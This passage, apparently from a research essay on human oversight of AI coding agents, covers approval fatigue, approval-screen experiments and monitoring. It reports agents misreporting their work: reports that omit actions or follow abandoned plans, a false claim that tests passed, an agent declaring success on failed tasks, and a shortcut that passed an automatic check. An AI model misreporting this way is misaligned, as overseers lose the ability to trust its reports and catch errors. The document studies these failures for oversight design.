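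The last row of the table illustrates a risk of displays that show only exceptions. Customers whose chats raised no alarm were almost as dissatisfied as those the program flagged as frustrated, so a supervisor who looked only at alerts would not have learned that they were unhappy. These customers did not come back with the same problem more often, so Wang and colleagues attributed their low ratings to the agent's style of communication.

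Sending more alerts also takes up more of the supervisor's time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If each of Ines's three agents asks one question every half-hour, she is interrupted six times an hour, and recovering for ten minutes each time would take up the whole hour. A dashboard could hold back a question about the wording of a button until she reaches a natural break, but it should interrupt her when an agent is about to change live customer data.

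### How many approvals a person can judge

Many agents ask permission before a risky action, so the person sees it in time to stop it. This works only if they judge the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. This decline, called *approval fatigue*, is a particular problem for software that learns from past approvals what to allow, because a tired person's clicks may not reflect what they want.

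*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action went through automatically, in some cases because users had turned off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products are a raw command on a single line.

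Showing the effect of an action is harder when the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

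In one experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The first screen had a short description of the action, and the second had its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth had the same facts as the third, plus a sentence above the buttons stating the action's combined effect, with the supporting log entries highlighted. The sensitivity and criterion in the table are calculated from the published counts, with refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit.

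| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Log in time order | 33% | 88% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, effect stated | 24% | 86% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

People who had more evidence were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from simply having the evidence. Stating the effect was associated with a further drop of about eight points in unsafe approvals, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point drop to a 4-point rise. People decided about five seconds faster when the effect was stated than when they had the log.

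The last two screens both used text and differed only in how they arranged the facts, so comparing them does not test words against pictures. The statement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps: people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The statement was always correct in this experiment. In a separate test without participants, the program meant to produce such statements flagged 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to test whether people catch a wrong or incomplete statement.

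At these speeds, 200 requests would take 54 minutes with the short description, 129 minutes with the log and 111 minutes with the effect stated. Few people would spend two hours a day on this, so the better screens are realistic only if there are fewer requests. A *sandbox*, a closed-off area where the agent can act without asking, is one way to reduce them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. The same cut would leave 32 of the 200 requests, which would take about 18 minutes with the effect stated. The reduction is safe only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

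*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models what happens when software sends a tiring reviewer more and more requests. Safety rises at first and then falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ines's agents take 200 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful, and that software sends her the riskiest-looking ones:

- With 20 requests, 6 of them harmful, she is alert and catches 90 per cent, or 5.4.
- With 60 requests, 9 of them harmful, she catches 75 per cent, or about 6.8.
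- With all 200, she is clicking through them and catches 30 per cent, or 3.

The peak in the middle follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires at this rate. The reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* were simulated too, and the paper calls for a study with people to measure the real curve. Hossain and colleagues' experiment can't provide that measurement, because 12 decisions in a 20-minute session are too few to tire anyone, and half the requests were unsafe, a much higher share than at work.

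*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction to keep them engaged, and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. However, people may also disagree less because the agent has improved. The approval rate is also hard to interpret. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of requests, and someone who approves everything approves 100 per cent. To tell them apart, a company would have to plant unsafe requests, as experimenters do, and count the refusals.

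## What agents' reports leave out and what supervisors read

Experimenters can plant unsafe requests and count how many people refuse them. In everyday work nobody knows in advance which actions are bad, but researchers can compare agents' logs with what the agents told their supervisors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Where a session had a stated plan, a log of actions and a closing message, the researchers compared all three.

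### How much of the log a report covers

*Omission* is the share of an agent's actions that its report doesn't refer to:

*omission = 1 − (actions that a claim in the report refers to / all actions in the log)*

Suppose Ines's second agent, which is repairing the test that fails at random, has a log of ten actions. It reads five files, edits the test and runs it. Then it changes the shared settings so that every test in the shop's code gets three times as long to finish, and reads two more files. Its closing message is "I fixed the timing problem in the checkout test, and the test now passes." The two claims correspond to the edit and the test run, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

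In the 5,115 real sessions that had both a log and a report, mean omission was 0.906, so an average report referred to about 9 per cent of the agent's actions. Much of this omission follows from the lengths of the sessions and reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action. Under this rule, a report with four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7 per cent. The sentence "I updated all twelve files that use the old column" would count as one action out of twelve.

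Omission also treats all actions alike. It counts the change to the settings as one missing action among eight, the same as reading a file. Ines doesn't need to hear about the seven files the agent read, but she would want to know about the settings change, because slow code that used to fail its tests may now pass.

*Recoverability* is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. In this study, a small language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running something. The researchers scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. The average score was 0.20 and the median 0.14, where a perfect list scores 1.

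Length explains most of this too. If a report describes four of 59 actions and the model lists all four correctly, F1 is 0.13. The researchers also told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. A developer would infer some of these, knowing that an agent usually reads a file before editing it. People may therefore recover more than a fifth of the log, but the study had no human readers.

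Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so Ines couldn't use the brevity of a report to decide which work to check.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

The agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of the steps in their stated plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the closing message then described the plan or the work. They call a lean towards the plan *narrative repair*:

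*repair = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log*

Each share is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of steps in the report. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

Suppose the test-repairing agent had planned to run the test until it failed, edit it and run it again. Apart from the reading, its log contains an edit, a run and another edit. If it reports "I reproduced the failure, fixed the test and confirmed the fix", the reported steps are run, edit, run. All three match the plan, but at most two match the log in order, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

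In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median lean towards the plan was exactly zero and 39 per cent of values were positive, so reports did not generally favour the plan. However, they leaned towards it more as the agent departed further from it, with a correlation of 0.55. When an agent followed its plan exactly, the report was typically closer to the log. In the sessions with the greatest departures, it was typically closer to the abandoned plan. The relationship barely changed when the researchers accounted for the length of the three records.

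Some of the link may still come from how the two numbers are calculated. A log that contains few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises the measured departure and the measured repair together. The study also sorted all actions into only six types, and running a script on a copy of the data is the same type as running a test suite. If Ines's phone-number agent had run its tests twice, the extra run could have been counted as the missing rehearsal, and the agent would have appeared to follow its plan. The 28 per cent could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because about one in five of the steps listed by the program that extracted the plans were not in the agent's text.

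Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent. Their measure concerns the order of steps a report implies, and a report can describe the steps badly but still be right about the result.

### Brief reports and false ones

The test-repairing agent's original message left out 80 per cent of its actions but contained nothing false. To find false claims, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to judge whether the log supported each claim. Simple rules, such as checking whether the log mentioned a file named in the claim, settled 45 per cent of the claims. A language model judged most of the others, and this part of the study failed its validation.

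The researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 56 per cent of them. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.185, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. The model had found support for 67 per cent of these claims, while the researchers found it for 36 per cent. They therefore concluded only that the model's overall estimate, that 35 per cent of claims lacked support, is probably too low. The hand-checked sample can't replace that estimate because it covers only the claims that were too hard for the simple rules.

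One agent in the sample reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files for text. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log had no such command. Both claims were unsupported because the agent stated a result without the action that would have produced it. About a third of all claims were about results, and a supervisor most needs to check those. An unsupported claim can still be true, for example if the developer ran the tests in another window.

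### Claims of success on failed tasks

A benchmark can check whether an agent's claim is true because it scores the result independently. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a set of jobs in ordinary desktop software such as spreadsheets and image editors. The agent's average score was 82.9, above the human reference score of 72.4, but it failed to complete 71 tasks.

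| | Ended with a claim of success | Ended without one |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks (290) | 267 | 23 |
| Failed tasks (71) | 64 | 7 |

The agent claimed success after 92 per cent of the tasks it completed and 90 per cent of those it failed. It completed 80.3 per cent of its tasks overall, and a supervisor who knew only that rate could raise the estimated chance of success to just 80.7 per cent after reading a claim of success. In 61 of its 64 false claims, the agent mentioned no obstacle. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

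In 83 per cent of the failed runs, the agent's logged reasoning included phrases that suggested trouble, such as "not working" or "different approach". In one of these runs, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked the task as done. But 45 per cent of the successful runs also contained such phrases, so a supervisor who opened every run containing one of them would open 190 runs to find 59 failures.

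Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. Most of their results come from one model in one setup. A weaker model completed 32 per cent of the tasks, and 45 per cent of its claims of success were true, so its claims did provide some evidence of success.

One alarm relies on signs such as repeated actions, long output and unusual changes on the screen, rather than on the agent's claims. In a test that limited false alarms to 10 per cent of successful runs, it caught 42 per cent of failures, half of them at least 31 steps before the end. Once a run was over, the total amount of text the agent had produced predicted failure almost as well as the full set of signs, and an overview screen could easily show that total. However, the alarm was weak on quick failures that gave few of these signs, and a run that skips its rehearsal is likely to be one of them.

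### Choices that users don't hear about

The new time limit in Ines's test settings is neither a false claim nor a failure. It is a choice that she might have approved, if the agent had mentioned it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published in October 2026, presents a benchmark for finding such choices. It has three parts:

- The researchers deleted requirements from a task document, so that a finished program contained rules nobody had asked for. One example is how to score unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking.
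- In other programs they changed documented behaviour in ways that the existing tests didn't detect, such as accepting answers that are similar to the right one instead of identical.
- They took 100 real coding sessions and chose the ones that ended in a user objecting to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

The monitors were eight language models, not people. On the real sessions, none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures of finding the choice and the evidence for it. These sessions are the closest to Ines's work, but their choices were identified by users' objections, so choices that users didn't notice are missing.

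A program that used no language model sorted each session into units made up of what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. Seven of the eight models identified the choices better with this grouping, by 1 to 10 percentage points. People might benefit too, since they also have to connect a request on one page with an action many pages later, but this test didn't include them.

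### Linking each claim to its evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a display that links each claim in an agent's report to the log. A claim about an action would link to that action, and a claim about a result would link to the action that checked it. If no such action exists, the display would mark the claim. For example, "All tests pass" would have a visible gap beside it if the agent hadn't run any tests.

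The link has to lead to a check of the action's result, because the action may not have had the effect the agent describes. In the pizza order, for example, only a link to a later view of the cart would have shown that an item was missing.

Such links would do less for Ines. The phone-number agent's claim that all 212 tests passed is true and would link to a real test run. The word "verified" would probably link to the same run, so no link would be missing. She could catch the problem only if the link also showed what kind of data the tests used. Links also can't reveal the new time limit, because the agent made no claim about it. To show it, the display would have to list actions that no claim mentions. With 59 actions and four claims, that list could have 55 entries unless a program picked out the important ones, which the eight models did poorly.

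A program would also have to make the links. Rules can handle claims that name a file or a command, but the model that judged the harder claims in this study often called them supported when the researchers couldn't find any support. A display that relied on this model would show many meaningless links, much like the green ticks in the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Linking only the claims that simple rules can match and leaving the rest visibly unlinked would be safer, even though some of the unlinked claims would be true.

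### What developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They found four forms of oversight:

- Setting limits before the work starts. One developer kept a list of things that the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings.
- Planning with the agent, for example by revising its plan, splitting the task into small pieces or writing the hardest few lines of code themselves.
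- Watching the agent work, which they rarely did.
- Reviewing the result, which they talked about most.

Developers who followed a run mostly relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long running time. Some who noticed a problem found that correcting the agent didn't get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

Reviews varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code for a production system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Most reviews relied on shortcuts. Developers treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, which is the mistake Ines would be making. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes, and trusted the agent more when they knew little about the subject. One released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked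 legit." That developer read the complete record but may not have known enough to spot a mistake.

As a shortcut for checking large changes, another developer asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moves through the code, then checked that the parts were present and connected correctly. The diagram is close to a direct display of the program's structure. But the agent that wrote the code also draws the diagram, so a misunderstanding could appear in both.

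Several developers judged the agent's work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often drop planned steps, and that the more steps they drop, the more their reports tend to resemble the plan. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find the closest match when the agent has dropped the most steps. However, departures from the plan did not predict whether the developer would later change the agent's code, so many were probably harmless or even improvements. A display that raised an alarm at every departure would mostly waste people's time.

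Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers at a software company in the Philippines use the coding agent Cline. The engineers' experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten. Each asked the agent for a script that would find a particular spreadsheet and copy data from it.

All four participants paid close attention while planning. Once the agent began producing code, two of them looked around the room until it had a result or a question. Another, faced with a screen full of text, made the remark that became the paper's title. The participants judged the work mainly by whether the spreadsheet came out right. In a survey immediately afterwards, without access to the code, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first function did.

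Knowing the number of functions is a harsh test, since an engineer can look it up. The study had four people, one short task and no comparison group, so it can't show how common this pattern is. But one engineer did look further after noticing inconsistencies in the output, and kept correcting the agent until they were gone. These visible faults prompted more checking than the stream of text did. Catalan and colleagues suggest adding flowcharts and speech to coding agents, but neither would help much if it only presented the same steps in a new form, as the flowchart of the web agent's actions did.

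Users make similar complaints after longer use. Long and colleagues describe a six-week deployment of three research agents working at the same time, in which users reported "overwhelming information" that they couldn't manage. The team responded by sorting the agents' traces into categories. Long and colleagues also cite three week-long deployments of DoubleAgents, a tool that helps people organise events, where support for monitoring saved users time and reviewing effort. These results are encouraging for displays, but saving effort doesn't necessarily help users catch mistakes.

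### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Software companies have data on far more people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of its plans. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and arrives at a natural pause, while a permission request usually concerns a single command in the middle of the work. This difference in rejection rates is consistent with the behaviour of the four engineers, who paid most attention during planning. However, agents may also propose unsuitable plans more often than unsafe commands, and some users may reject plans because they have changed their minds.

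To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study. At some point in each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of one request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop resembles the reviewer fatigue that *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start.

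The testers did much worse than the people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with the most basic screen. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, whereas the testers got only one unsafe request in a whole session, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own files.

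Anthropic uses these results to argue for auto mode, in which a program checks each action and blocks the ones it judges risky. The program blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published no false-alarm rates for the testers or the program in this study, so readers cannot calculate their sensitivity. However, a gap this large is unlikely to come from a difference in false-alarm rates alone.

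Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Many users had already given up on permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. As step-by-step approval disappears, supervisors depend more on noticing trouble and on reading the report at the end. Auto mode targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so there is no obvious reason it would stop the phone-number agent from opening a pull request.

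According to The Decoder's account of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and do so more often as they gain experience. The blog post *The Data Is In, and It's Weird* (2026) puts the figure for experienced users above 40 per cent and adds that they also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of around 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. It describes this rise of four percentage points as a near doubling, while The Decoder says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

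According to the blog post, these figures reflect a new style of supervision in which people delegate more and step in more. That may be right, but someone who has switched off approvals can no longer stop an agent by refusing a request, so some interruptions may be replacing refusals. The figures also don't show how often the agent was wrong when people interrupted it, or how often it was wrong and nobody interrupted.

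### Whether displays can make up for a lack of time and power

A better display might help people who skim reports and click through requests, but Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026), think that relying on one puts too much of the burden on the user. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, control it, and step in while there is still time. They say companies tend to supply pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge and observation people need to decide when to use them. Employers, they add, then make someone responsible without giving them the time, training or authority for the job. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

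The amount of reading alone makes their point plausible. They describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them all would take half an hour at an average speed.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows what a good display can do and its limits. Scientists there were testing how well agents could analyse videos of fruit flies, and one task was to classify the movements of a fly's legs. A researcher checked such work with a plot showing the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. Like the leaking-tank rectangle, this direct display works because the way a fly walks limits what the data can look like.

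The same plot can also hide a frame-numbering mistake. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, it attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the lines still alternate and the software reports no errors. In another task, an agent had to average the speed of a group of flies but used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, its answer was close enough to the true average to pass the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked.

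These scientists had the expertise to judge the work and were free to reject it, but they still needed to examine the method separately. Time and authority are therefore not enough on their own. Anthropic's testers also had the authority to refuse a dangerous command, but most approved it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, from August 2026, argues that supervising agents wears away the skills that supervision requires. It says better tools are necessary but insufficient, because explanations can be wrong or encourage misplaced trust, and no screen prevents fatigue over a long day or gives supervisors expertise they lack. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour reports that are easy to approve over reports that are easy to check.

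The loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence for lasting damage to skills is indirect. It includes developers' own descriptions and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, neither of which measured whether experienced supervisors catch fewer errors. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is better evidence that attention fades within a session, but a break might restore it. Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, *The Oversight Fallacy* and the study that interviewed 17 developers, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

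The argument about time is stronger. Suppose Ines has 30 minutes a day for checking, and her agents produce 30 results that each take 4 minutes to check properly. She can check 7 or 8 of them, about a quarter. A display that halved the time per check would let her check half. But if her manager then doubled the number of agents because supervision had become easier, she would again check only a quarter, and twice as many results would go unchecked as before the new display. Developers with Long and colleagues' dashboard also used it to finish more tickets, as the task encouraged them to do.

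A display can make a check easier, but the employer decides how many checks there are to do and who has time for them. Passi and Singh ask organisations to count supervision as part of a person's workload and to settle in advance who may stop an agent, cancel its access or demand that it redo the work. They object to relying on displays alone, but they do want companies that build agents to let users click on any part of a result and see the steps behind it.

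*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also lists a remedy that needs hardly any design work, having people write down their own view before they see the agent's. Before opening the phone-number agent's report, Ines could note that she will accept the migration only if the script has run on the copy of the customer data. When she then read "Complete and verified" in the report, she would know that she still had to check this, and which database name to search for in the log. The note takes her a minute for each task, and people tend to dislike systems that slow them down like this.
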